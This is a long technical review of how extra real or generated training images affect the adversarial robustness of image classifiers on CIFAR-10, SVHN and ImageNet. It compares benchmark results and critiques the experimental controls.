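Most of the benefit came from the extra images, and their true labels added very little. Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits, allows a direct test because its 531,000 extra images are labeled. Training on the 73,000 core images gave robust accuracy of 75.3% at an ℓ∞ strength of 4/255. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, and using their true labels instead raised it to 86.4%.

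Carmon and colleagues removed most of the CIFAR-10 labels before training the labeller. With 8,000 labels and the extra images, robust accuracy roughly matched that of the best earlier model trained on all 50,000 labels, and with 2,000 labels it was about 2 points lower.

Carmon and colleagues also varied the number of extra images. With 100,000, the gain was about half as large as with 500,000. With 40,000, the model did slightly worse than TRADES on the original images alone. They suspect their training settings didn't suit such a small extra set. They had not retuned the settings for each amount, so they warn against extrapolating the trend.

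In another test, they mixed randomly chosen images into the selected ones and kept the total at 500,000. When about 80% of the images were selected ones, robust accuracy was close to that from training on selected images alone. Using only random images brought almost no gain, but none of the mixtures reduced ℓ∞ robust accuracy below that of a network trained without extra data.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of baseline

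In long adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images can peak and then fall while clean accuracy keeps rising, which is called robust overfitting. Carmon and colleagues saw it when they trained on the original images alone but not when they added the 500,000 extra ones. Extra data can therefore both raise peak robust accuracy and prevent the later decline.

The second benefit can make a comparison of final models misleading, because early stopping would have provided part of the apparent gain without extra data. With the settings they used for self-training but no extra images, the final model had a robust accuracy of 50.8%, so the extra data gained 11.7 points. But when they used the published TRADES settings on the same kind of network and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation robust accuracy, they got 54.1% without extra data, which reduced the gain to 8.4 points.

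Standard ways of altering the original images were a poor substitute for new ones. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each training image, raised robust accuracy by about 4 points over an overfitted baseline but still fell short of the published TRADES model. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of transformations, did not help. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) later found that augmentation could help a lot when combined with averaging the network's weights during training.

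### Unsupervised adversarial training

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently developed a similar method. They also proved a version of the Gaussian result that needs only one labelled example, again with a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ unlabelled ones.

Their unsupervised adversarial training (UAT) has two forms. With fixed targets, an ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels once, and the training attack then looks for changes that make the robust network's predictions differ from those labels. This is nearly the same as robust self-training, but with the loss of Mądry and colleagues in place of the TRADES loss. With online targets, training applies the second TRADES term to the unlabelled images, so the network's own changing predictions serve as the targets instead of pseudo-labels. A combined version,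 UAT++, uses both losses.

Fixed targets worked better than online targets on CIFAR-10 when there were many unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues found a larger difference in a similar test. Robust accuracy was 56.5% when they applied only the second TRADES term to the extra images, compared with 62.5% for full robust self-training. They suggest that the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to be useful as direct training targets, whereas a robust network's own predictions are less accurate.

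For their main test, Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treated 32,000 other training images as unlabelled. The best method that didn't use the unlabelled images had a robust accuracy of 32.5%. UAT++, which used them, reached 54.1%, and a model trained with the true labels of all the images reached 55.5%. The extra images therefore raised robust accuracy by 21.6 points without their labels, compared with 23 points with them.

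Wrong pseudo-labels did little damage to robust accuracy. It stayed nearly flat as the share of random label errors rose from 1% to 20%, and fell by less than 10 points when half of the labels were wrong. Uesato and colleagues think this is because the extra images mainly teach the network to keep its prediction constant around each image, which even a mislabelled image can help with. In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy fell almost as fast as errors rose when the errors came from a weak labeller.

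Next, they added images from 80 Million Tiny Images to the whole CIFAR-10 training set. They kept images whose search keyword matched one of the ten classes, ranked them by an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, and took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 for each class. They tested the models with a common 20-step attack and with MultiTargeted, a stronger ℓ∞ attack. The number after each method is the network's depth.

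| Training | Extra images | Clean (%) | 20-step attack (%) | MultiTargeted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 34 | none | 84.92 | 57.11 | 52.58 |
| UAT++, 34 | 100,000 | 86.04 | 59.41 | 52.64 |
| UAT++, 34 | 200,000 | 85.85 | 62.18 | 53.35 |
| UAT++, 34 | 500,000 | 78.34 | 58.04 | 48.99 |
| UAT++, 70 | 200,000 | 86.75 | 62.89 | 55.04 |
| UAT++, 106 | 200,000 | 86.46 | 63.65 | 56.30 |

At a depth of 34, the 200,000 extra images seem to add 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.77 under MultiTargeted. Most of the apparent gain came from images that a stronger attack could still make the network misclassify. The 3.72-point improvement that Uesato and colleagues report as a new record also needed a network three times as deep. They did not train TRADES at that depth, so it is unclear how much of the record was due to the extra data.

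The model trained with 500,000 extra images was worse than TRADES under MultiTargeted and lost more than 6 points of clean accuracy. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of irrelevant images in that set, which is plausible because their ranking classifier knew only the ten classes and couldn't reject images of anything else. But Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 entirely random images without losing robust accuracy, so irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. Uesato and colleagues also noticed that their networks underfitted the larger training sets, with low robust accuracy even on the training images. With a bigger network or longer training, the extra images might have improved the results.

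The two methods looked about equally good at first. Under a 20-step attack, the best model of Uesato and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.65%, and that of Carmon and colleagues, who used robust self-training, had 63.1%. Under RobustBench's standard test, which is much stronger, the two models have robust accuracies of 56.03% and 59.53%. TRADES has 53.08% on that test, so robust self-training's lead over it fell from 7.1 points to 6.4.

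### Generated images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew the dataset because it contained offensive pictures. By then it had become the usual source of extra images for CIFAR-10. Images from a generative model could replace it without any outside data.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, fit both a generative model and an ordinary classifier to the original training set. They sample images from the generator and use the classifier to give them pseudo-labels. They then train the robust network on

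$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Bigr]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y(x))\Bigr]$$

Here ŷ(x) is the pseudo-label and α is the weight on original images. An α of 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and an α of 0 uses only generated images.

Generated images can help even though the generator is fitted to the same 50,000 images and adds no information about the world, because the robust network doesn't make full use of those images. The ordinary classifier is accurate on many images outside the training set, and each generated image gives the robust network another example on which to learn to match that classifier and keep its own prediction stable. Flipped and cropped copies of the training images help less because they stay close to the originals.

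Gowal and colleagues tested the idea with a deliberately crude generator. For each CIFAR-10 class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples. The resulting million images were extremely blurry. Training on them still raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points when 80% of each batch were original images. Any share of original images from 50% to 90% helped, and performance dropped at lower shares.

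The best ratio of original to generated images depends on how realistic the generated images are. Gowal and colleagues show that a network of limited size can do as well as one trained on the true distribution if the labeller classifies every realistic image correctly and the generator reproduces the true distribution exactly. If the generated images are blurry, the network uses part of its capacity on images unlike any in the test set, which is consistent with the drop seen when less than 50% of the images are original. For a network of unlimited capacity, the generator needs only some chance of producing realistic images, but it must never produce images that are adversarial for the labeller. No real system fully meets these conditions, but they suggest that better generators should allow a smaller share of original images.

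"Improving Robustness using Generated Data" compared four image generators and found that images from a denoising diffusion model covered the real distribution best. Training on these images gave a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 66.10% under ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and 78.31% under ℓ2 changes of 128/255. The previous best results without outside data were 57.14% and 74.50%.

### Gains by amount of data

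The CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench allows a rough comparison of different kinds and amounts of extra data. The first two models in the table below come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which trained the same network with and without real extra images. The other three come from Rebuffi and colleagues, Gowal and colleagues, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2023). All five networks are 70 layers deep.

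| Extra images | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Real images | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 1 million generated (Rebuffi and colleagues) | 88.54 | 64.20 |
| 100 million generated (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 50 million generated (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The 100 million generated images gave about the same robust accuracy as the real ones but lower clean accuracy. On three network sizes, the models that Gowal and colleagues trained on 100 million images are only 1.8 to 2.7 points more robust than those that Rebuffi and colleagues trained on one million. The two sets of models also differ in other training details, so this small difference may not be due only to the number of images.

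Wang and colleagues did better with half as many images. They used a newer diffusion model and generated each image for a chosen class, so they did not need a separate labeller. On a smaller, 28-layer network, they reached 67.31% robust accuracy with 20 million images, compared with 63.38% for Gowal and colleagues with 100 million. Better images are a likely reason, but again the training details differed.

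Network size also affects robust accuracy. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag and colleagues, 2021) has three models on the ranking, each trained with 10 million generated images. Their robust accuracies range from 55.54% for the smallest network to 62.79% for the largest. A 7-point difference between two entries may therefore be unrelated to the data.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images for each. According to RobustBench, 70-layer networks have a robust accuracy of 30.03% without extra data, 34.64% with one million generated images, 36.88% with real images and 42.66% with 50 million generated images.

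In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues tried to separate these influences by fitting curves that predict robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the generated ones. According to the curves, earlier record models had used more computation than their accuracy required. With a more efficient balance of these factors and 300 million generated images, they trained a network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

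According to the same curves, robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, however much data and computation go into training. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some attacks had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. The agreement is suggestive, but the predicted limit is 16 points above the accuracy of any model they trained, and the human study was small. A safer conclusion is that, by their estimates, going far beyond 74% through scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

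### The current ranking

As of April 2026, that network was still first in the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255. The second entry, MeanSparse, modifies the same network after training. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is higher, at 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the modification lowers this to 73.10%. Each of the top ten models was trained on at least 20 million generated images or builds on a network that was. The same is true of the top six on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues' model is still first with 42.66%.

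The latest papers in either ranking are from 2024. Researchers have to submit their models, so the lack of newer entries doesn't prove that progress has stopped.

RobustBench has a column for extra data, but it covers only images from outside the original dataset. Models trained on hundreds of millions of generated images are listed as using none. Someone looking for a baseline without extra data also needs to read the note under each entry.

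Both rankings use one attack type at one strength, and most of the leading models were trained against that same attack. Similarly, in the earlier studies, Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. trained and tested their main models with ℓ∞ attacks, and Gowal et al. reported ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results. The rise from 57% to 74% is therefore good evidence that extra data improves robustness to the training attack. The rankings would not have changed if models had become easier to fool by warping or recolouring images over the same period.

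## Testing each attack separately: the CIFAR-10 experiment

Dai and colleagues tested whether extra data helps against attacks other than the one used in training. They trained networks with and without extra data and tested them on all nine attack types in MultiRobustBench. Extra data raised mean CR, the average ratio of a network's accuracy under each attack to that of a model trained for that attack, whichever training attack they used. But when they compared individual attack types for networks trained against LPIPS attacks, they found that robustness to StAdv warping and ReColor recolouring had fallen markedly.

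### The set-up

Every network was a ResNet-18. The extra data were one million of the DDPM images that Gowal and colleagues generated for CIFAR-10, and each training batch contained 150 original images and 350 generated ones. Most runs lasted 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters. Dai and colleagues trained three networks for each condition and, from each run, kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images.

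They made this comparison for four kinds of training. Three each used a single attack type, with changes of up to 0.5 in LPIPS, 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2. The fourth combined ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks through stochastic adversarial training, which picks one at random each time. These joint runs lasted only 30 epochs.

The test uses 181 attack settings, counting the unaltered images as one. ℓ2 training at 0.5 covers only five of them, namely the unaltered images and the four weakest ℓ2 attacks. The table's second column gives this count for each kind of training, and the other columns give the effect of adding the generated images.

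| Training attack | Settings covered in training | Mean CR | Minimum CR | Stability constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 21 | Rises, to 69.14 | About the same | About the same |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | Rises | No significant change | Improves |
| ℓ2 | 5 | Rises | Falls | Improves |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ jointly | 16 | Rises | Rises | No significant change |

Dai and colleagues print only one score from this experiment as a number, the 69.14. The others, including every minimum and the LPIPS-trained networks' mean CR without extra data, appear only in plots. The plots have error bars from the three runs, but "significant" here describes those plots, not the result of a statistical test.

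The gains in mean CR extend well beyond the attacks used in training. With ℓ2 training, even a gain of 20 points on each of the five covered settings would add only 0.55 points to mean CR, so most of any sizeable rise must come from stronger ℓ2 attacks or other attack types. Someone who only wants better average performance over these attacks has good reason to add the generated images, whichever of the four kinds of training they use.

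If the minimum ratio falls, at least one attack has become more effective, because the setting with the lowest ratio afterwards must have had a higher ratio before. The ℓ2 result therefore indicates a loss on at least one attack, although Dai and colleagues don't identify which. A minimum that stays the same or rises doesn't rule out losses on other attacks, so the joint result shows only that the worst ratio improved.

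With ℓ2 training, the stability constant improved even though the minimum CR fell. Both can happen because the constant compares the training attack only with attacks of nearly equal difficulty. The strongest elastic attacks are probably much harder than any ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, so a further loss on them would lower the minimum CR without affecting the constant.

### Gains and losses under LPIPS training

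Dai and colleagues break the effect of extra data down by attack type only for LPIPS training. For each type, they plot the lowest CR over its twenty strengths:

| Effect of extra data on the lowest CR | Attack types |
|---|---|
| Rises | LPIPS, ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, ℓ1 JPEG, ℓ∞ JPEG |
| No gain | Elastic |
| Falls markedly | StAdv, ReColor |

The losses are surprising because LPIPS training is supposed to protect against these two attacks. Extra data improved robustness to the LPIPS attack but not to either of them.

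Neither summary score shows the losses. Elastic attacks have the lowest ratio of the nine types, so they set the overall minimum, which is meant to describe the worst case. Suppose the lowest ratio is 2 for elastic attacks and 30 for StAdv. Extra data could halve the StAdv ratio to 15, and the overall minimum would still be 2.

Mean CR can rise because six of the nine types gain and only two lose. If the average ratio rose by 5 points for each of the six and fell by 10 points for each of the two, mean CR would still rise by 1.1 points. These numbers are hypothetical because the plots show each type's lowest ratio, not its average.

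That choice of plot also makes the breakdown less useful for judging weaker attacks. The lowest ratio for a type is usually at its strongest setting, which is ε = 0.1 for both StAdv and ReColor. With no attack (ε = 0), the networks with extra data are more accurate. If the losses are indeed at the strongest setting, the accuracy curves with and without extra data must cross somewhere in between. Whether to use extra data would then depend on where they cross, which the published breakdown doesn't show.

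Dai and colleagues say in their conference slides that spatial attacks generally dominate the worst-case scores. That is true of the overall minimum, which elastic attacks determine. But one of the two attacks that show losses from extra data is not spatial, since it changes colours without moving any pixels.

### Extra data on the leaderboard

MultiRobustBench also ranks 16 existing models, two of which allow a rough comparison of training with and without extra real images. Both come from *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) and were trained jointly on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. One also uses robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method of adding pseudo-labelled real images. The table shows these two models and the four others for which Dai and colleagues give leading scores.

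| Model | Extra data | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean CR | Minimum CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training with self-training | Unlabelled real images | 88.87 | 67.76 | At most 2.47 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues, ℓ2 training | 1 million generated images | 91.79 | 65.44 | At most 2.47 |
| Joint training | None | 81.45 | 63.54 | At most 2.47 |
| Variation regularization, LPIPS training | None | 72.47 | Below 63.54 | 3.30 |
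| Perceptual adversarial training | None | 71.58 | Below 63.54 | 3.04 |
| Manifold regularization | None | 72.14 | Below 63.54 | 2.47 |

Variation regularization penalises a model when its outputs differ across altered versions of the same image. Manifold regularization uses random changes instead of adversarial ones. The upper limits in the last column follow from the ranking, since 2.47 is the third-highest minimum.

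Self-training raised the joint model's mean CR by 4.22 points and its clean accuracy by 7.42 points, but its stability constant worsened from 1,494 to 1,901. Both models have very low minima, and without their exact values it is impossible to tell whether the worst case improved.

The three models with the highest minimum CR were all trained without extra data. This is weak evidence that extra data hurts the worst case, because only three of the 16 models use any, and a random ranking would leave all of them out of the top three about half the time. Two of the top three models were trained with LPIPS attacks, which is a more obvious explanation for their high scores. No model on the leaderboard combines LPIPS training with extra data.

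One leaderboard result seems to go against the pattern. An ℓ∞-trained network from Rebuffi and colleagues that used generated images has the highest mean CR on elastic attacks, 38.48, even though the elastic attack sets the minimum elsewhere. The perceptual adversarial training model, which used no generated images, has the best score on StAdv, 50.35.

This counterexample is imperfect because the leaderboard has no matching version of that network trained without generated images, so its elastic score might have been even higher without them. The score is also an average over twenty strengths, whereas the breakdown for LPIPS training uses the lowest ratio. A network can do well against weak elastic attacks and still fail almost completely against the strongest one.

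Like RobustBench, the MultiRobustBench website counts only real images as extra data, so it would list the models from Rebuffi and colleagues as trained without extra data.

### Attack-by-attack results for self-training

Madaan and colleagues report accuracy on each attack separately, so readers can check whether self-training helped against each one. They also trained an ℓ∞ model with self-training and, in a separate comparison, an ℓ∞ model with the same TRADES loss but no extra images. The table puts the matching models side by side. Each entry is an average over three runs.

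| Dataset and training | Extra data | Clean (%) | ℓ∞ (%) | ℓ1 (%) | ℓ2 (%) | Average (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, joint | No | 81.7 | 41.4 | 65.4 | 65.2 | 57.2 | 41.4 |
| CIFAR-10, joint | Yes | 88.7 | 47.2 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 64.9 | 47.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ only | No | 84.7 | 48.9 | 32.3 | 57.8 | 46.3 | 31.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ only | Yes | 88.9 | 54.9 | 36.0 | 59.5 | 50.1 | 35.7 |
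| SVHN, joint | No | 92.6 | 34.2 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 57.4 | 34.2 |
| SVHN, joint | Yes | 96.3 | 43.8 | 78.9 | 72.6 | 65.1 | 43.8 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ only | No | 93.9 | 49.9 | 4.2 | 26.7 | 26.9 | 4.1 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ only | Yes | 95.6 | 60.9 | 3.5 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 3.5 |

With joint training, accuracy on every attack and union accuracy improved on both datasets. This agrees with Dai and colleagues' joint-training result, in which minimum CR also rose. However, joint training is an easier test because it includes all three attack types.

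The ℓ∞ models are more informative about unseen attacks. On CIFAR-10, extra data raised their ℓ∞ accuracy by 6 points, ℓ1 accuracy by 3.7 and ℓ2 accuracy by 1.7. Madaan and colleagues conclude that self-training with ℓ∞ attacks overfits to ℓ∞ changes, since its union accuracy is 11.5 points below that of joint training with the same extra data. But union accuracy is even lower without the extra images, so the weakness comes from training on one attack type, and on CIFAR-10 the extra images reduced it slightly.

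On SVHN, the average rose by 4.2 points while union accuracy fell from 4.1% to 3.5%, because accuracy on ℓ1 attacks fell. This is the same pattern as on CIFAR-10, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the fall in union accuracy is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between runs (0.4 to 0.5 points) and starts close to zero.

Joint training on CIFAR-10 also took much longer with the extra data, at 78.5 hours compared with 8.4 hours without it. Madaan and colleagues don't report results from training for 78.5 hours on the original images alone, so their comparison can't separate the effect of new images from that of longer training. Without new data, robust overfitting would probably limit the benefit of the extra hours.

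### Minima near zero

The minimum CR results in the main experiment are much less informative than the breakdown by attack type. Dai and colleagues note that ℓ∞ training quickly brings minimum CR close to zero, so extra data can hardly lower it further. Extra data could therefore have made the strongest attacks more effective under ℓ∞ training even though minimum CR showed "no significant change".

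The fall under ℓ2 training is harder to dismiss, since the score must have had some room to fall. Its practical importance is still doubtful, because a small further loss matters little to anyone deciding whether to deploy a network that fails on nearly every image either way.

This objection doesn't apply to the StAdv and ReColor losses under LPIPS training, because a ratio can fall markedly only if it starts well above zero. These two losses are therefore better evidence that extra data can hurt than the change in any of the four overall minima.

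### Differences in training

It's not clear that this experiment held everything but the extra data constant. Dai and colleagues give the batch composition for the runs with generated images but no batch size for the runs without them. Their other ResNet experiments used batches of 256. If the runs without generated images did too, and an epoch means one pass through the original images, those runs made about 20,000 weight updates in 100 epochs. The runs with generated images, which had 150 original images per batch, would have made about 33,000 and processed more than three times as many images in total. If an epoch instead includes a pass through all the generated images, the difference is much larger.

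Extra updates might account for the lack of a gain on elastic attacks, because longer LPIPS training lowered the minimum on those attacks in the same paper's runs without extra data. But longer training generally raised the minimum on the other unseen attacks, so extra updates do not explain the losses on StAdv and ReColor well. This makes it more likely that the generated images themselves caused those losses.

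Dai and colleagues selected checkpoints by their accuracy on the same test images that they used for the final scores, which biases the scores upwards. With 10,000 images, this bias is probably small, and it affects the networks trained both with and without extra data.

The second problem, robust overfitting, could matter more. If it occurred only without extra data, the best checkpoints without extra data would come earlier in training, perhaps around epoch 55 rather than epoch 95. Part of the measured difference would then come from the amount of training. Comparing the networks after the same number of updates, as well as at their best checkpoints, would show how much.

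### Weaker attacks and imperfect references

For this experiment, Dai and colleagues used weaker pixel attacks than the leaderboard does. They tested ℓ∞ and ℓ2 robustness with ten steps of PGD, and ℓ1 robustness with only APGD-CE, an automated version of PGD. The leaderboard uses two stronger attacks from AutoAttack, APGD-T and FAB-T. Dai and colleagues chose the weaker attacks to save computation, and they warn that the two sets of CR scores are not directly comparable.

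They nevertheless call 69.14 the best mean CR, comparing it with a leaderboard whose highest value is 67.76. Pixel attacks make up 60 of the 181 settings, so the lead would disappear if the stronger procedures lowered the network's ratios on those settings by an average of 4.2 points. A drop of that size is quite possible, so the record claim is not well supported.

The comparison between networks trained with and without extra data is more reliable, because both were tested against the same attacks. But the gains on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks could still shrink under stronger attacks, as happened with the gain that Uesato and colleagues measured.

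StAdv and ReColor have the opposite problem. Dai and colleagues ran both with 20 optimisation steps, as they did for the leaderboard. If 20 steps are enough to fool the network trained with extra data but not the one trained without it, a longer attack would reduce the measured loss. Running both attacks on both networks for several hundred steps would be a simple way to check this.

The reference models behind CR make the size of the losses somewhat uncertain. Laidlaw and colleagues found that training on the test attack at the usual strength is not the best defence against StAdv and ReColor on CIFAR-10. Perceptual adversarial training, which uses neither attack, did better, with 65% accuracy on StAdv and 71% on ReColor. Training on the test attack at double the usual strength did better still, with 76% and 81%.

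The reference accuracies for these two attacks may therefore be too low, which would make the ratios too high. For example, a loss of 5 percentage points in accuracy is a loss of 7.7 points of CR against a reference of 65%, but only 6.6 against a reference of 76%. A better reference would change the size of each loss, but a fall in accuracy at a given setting would still be a loss.

### One network and one kind of extra data

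All these networks are small compared with the ones that get the best results from extra data, which are 28 to 70 layers deep. A small network may not have enough capacity to fit a million new images without losing some of its resistance to unseen attacks. It is still unknown whether a larger network would avoid the losses on StAdv and ReColor. Dai and colleagues varied network size in a separate experiment, but without extra data.

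The source of the images could matter just as much. All the extra images in the controlled experiment were samples from one diffusion model, and they made up 70% of every batch. Real photographs vary in lighting, colour and viewpoint in ways that generated images may not fully reproduce, so they might have a different effect on robustness to recolouring or warping attacks. The leaderboard pair that used real images also used joint training, so comparing it with the LPIPS result can't separate the effect of the data from that of the training attack.

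A lower share of generated images might also reduce the losses, but Dai and colleagues tested only a 150-to-350 mixture. Repeating the LPIPS runs at several ratios, with the number of updates fixed, would show whether the losses grow with the share of generated images.

### Later evidence

As of 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the CIFAR-10 breakdown by attack type. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, ranks worst-case robustness to many attacks as the most important gap in the field. It names the benchmark by Dai and colleagues as the closest work, but notes that they offered no training method to close the gap between average and worst-case results. The review covers the benchmark as a whole and does not re-run the extra-data experiment.

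*OODRobustBench* (2023) is the closest to an independent check. It tests 706 models, most of them trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, on six unseen attacks: PPGD, LPA, ReColor, StAdv, a stronger version of the training attack, and a pixel attack whose size is measured differently. In a comparison of training techniques, extra images, both real and generated, raised average accuracy across the six attacks.

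The same comparison also measured effective robustness, which asks whether a model does better on unseen attacks than its accuracy on the training attack would predict:

$$\text{effective robustness}=R_{\text{unseen}}-\beta(R_{\text{training}})$$

Here $R_{\text{unseen}}$ is average accuracy over the six unseen attacks, $R_{\text{training}}$ is accuracy on the training attack, and β is a straight-line prediction fitted to many models. Extra data also raised this score, so it improved accuracy on unseen attacks by more than the usual trend predicts. Real images raised the score more than generated ones did. The sizes of these effects appear only in a bar chart.

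Comparing two published models gives a rough idea of the gain from extra data. TRADES, without extra data, has 52.68% accuracy on the ℓ∞ attack used in training and averages 26.54% over the six unseen attacks. The self-training model of Carmon and colleagues, which uses extra data, has 59.80% and 31.12%. Its average on the unseen attacks is 4.6 points higher, although the networks are not identical.

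The average gain of 4.6 points over six attacks supports the finding that extra data helps on average, but it doesn't show whether accuracy on StAdv fell. The six changes add up to 27.5 points, and one of them could still be a loss. A high average is also a poor predictor of StAdv accuracy. Among the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on the training attack explains 84% of the variation in the six-attack average, but only 10% of the variation in StAdv accuracy and 2% for LPA.

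For ReColor, the figure is 83%. A technique that makes an ℓ∞-trained network more robust to ℓ∞ changes will therefore usually make it more robust to recolouring too. The ReColor loss that Dai and colleagues found may be specific to LPIPS training. A loss on StAdv is also possible under ℓ∞ training, because ℓ∞ and StAdv accuracy are weakly linked.

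## Checking the pattern on larger datasets and other attacks

The StAdv and ReColor losses on CIFAR-10 come from one small network, one image generator and 32-by-32-pixel images. Studies of larger models allow a rougher check, because they rarely change only the amount of data and most use other attacks. They can show whether a better average hides losses on some attacks, but not whether warping and recolouring are especially affected.

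### A survey of 36 models

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models on ImageNet-1K, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The models' training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The tests comprised 24 attacks in six categories:

| Category | Change to the image | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
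| Random perturbations | Random shift in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness | 4 |
| Circle masks | Semi-transparent circles over the picture, at four opacities | 4 |
| Polygon masks | Semi-transparent grid of triangles or hexagons | 7 |
| Object cut-outs | Object pasted onto a black or noisy background | 3 |
| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather and digital corruption, at five severities | 5 |
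| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same classes | 1 |

These are mild black-box attacks, and none of them searches for the change that would fool a particular model on a particular image. A model that resists all 24 could still have zero robust accuracy against projected gradient descent, as ordinary networks usually do.

The study's score is the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that a model gets wrong after the attack. It is related to the accuracies used so far by

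$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{clean accuracy}\times(1-\text{attack success rate})$$

If a model's clean accuracy rises enough, it can therefore classify more attacked images correctly even when the attack's success rate against it also rises. For ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, Zimmerli and colleagues approximate the success rate by the relative drop in accuracy. On 19 attacks where they could compute both, the approximation underestimated the success rate by about 3 points on average.

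They average the success rates within each category and then across the six categories, so ImageNet-R, a single test, counts as much as the seven polygon masks combined.

### The effect of data after accounting for model size

A straight line fitted to the 36 averages gives

$$\text{ASR}=55.53-3.16\log_{10}x_{\text{data}}$$

where ASR is the mean attack success rate in percent and $x_{\text{data}}$ is the number of training images. Each tenfold increase in data goes with a fall of about 3.2 points. But larger models usually get more training data. In this sample, the correlation between the two sizes is 0.59. When Zimmerli and colleagues added the number of parameters to the fit, they got

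$$\text{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}x_{\text{data}}-12.53\log_{10}x_{\text{model}}$$

As the dataset grows from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the first line predicts a fall of 13.5 points, and the second predicts a fall of only 2 points for models of equal size. The fits have no error bars, so it isn't clear that 0.46 differs from zero.

Zimmerli and colleagues argue that the first line is more realistic because nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset. That is reasonable for someone choosing between finished models, but the second line is closer to the right comparison for someone who plans to retrain the same network on more images.

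Neither line accounts for how people chose the images. Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted separate lines to models trained on web-crawled data and to the rest. Both lines fall by about 4.4 points per tenfold increase in data, but the web-crawled one is 6 to 7 points higher throughout. The largest datasets tend to come from the web, so pooling the two groups makes the effect of quantity look smaller than it is within either group. The separate fits probably overstate the effect, though, because they leave out model size.

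Extra data helped much more against some categories of attack than others. The decline was steepest on ImageNet-R and moderate on the random perturbations and ImageNet-C. Zimmerli and colleagues say the likely reason is that web-scale datasets already contain paintings and sketches but little artificial noise or blur. If so, part of the average gain comes from training images that resemble the test images, and the gain would be smaller with a different choice of attacks.

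Two models of almost equal size differ much more under the strongest attack than they do on average. DINOv2-G learned from 142 million curated images without labels, and SigLIP2-SO400 learned from 22 billion images with captions. Each has about 1.14 billion parameters. The mean attack success rate is 10.3% against DINOv2-G and 15.6% against SigLIP2-SO400, but the strongest attack succeeds on 26.6% and 65.9% of images, respectively. The models also differ in training method, so the data may not be the cause, but training on 155 times as many images evidently did not protect SigLIP2-SO400 against its worst attack.

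### One architecture, three training sets

Zimmerli and colleagues make a closer comparison between several CLIP models with the same architecture, ViT-L/14, which has 428 million parameters. CLIP models learn to match images with captions and can then classify images without further training. MetaCLIP-400M is trained on 400 million image-caption pairs selected by their metadata, and the full MetaCLIP dataset has 2.5 billion pairs. DFN-2B has 2 billion pairs that passed a quality filter.

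The table gives success rates for 11 of the 24 attacks and the overall mean. The three numbers in a polygon mask's label, such as 6-7-2, are the number of sides per polygon, polygons per row and column, and polygons nested inside each other. The polygon masks shown have an opacity of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | MetaCLIP-400M (%) | DFN-2B (%) | MetaCLIP full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hue | 16.1 | 10.8 | 14.5 |
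| Circles, opacity 50 | 23.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Circles, opacity 80 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| Circles, opacity 110 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 55.6 |
| Circles, opacity 140 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 77.3 |
| Triangles, 3-7-2 | 43.1 | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| Hexagons, 6-4-2 | 48.8 | 53.2 | 51.3 |
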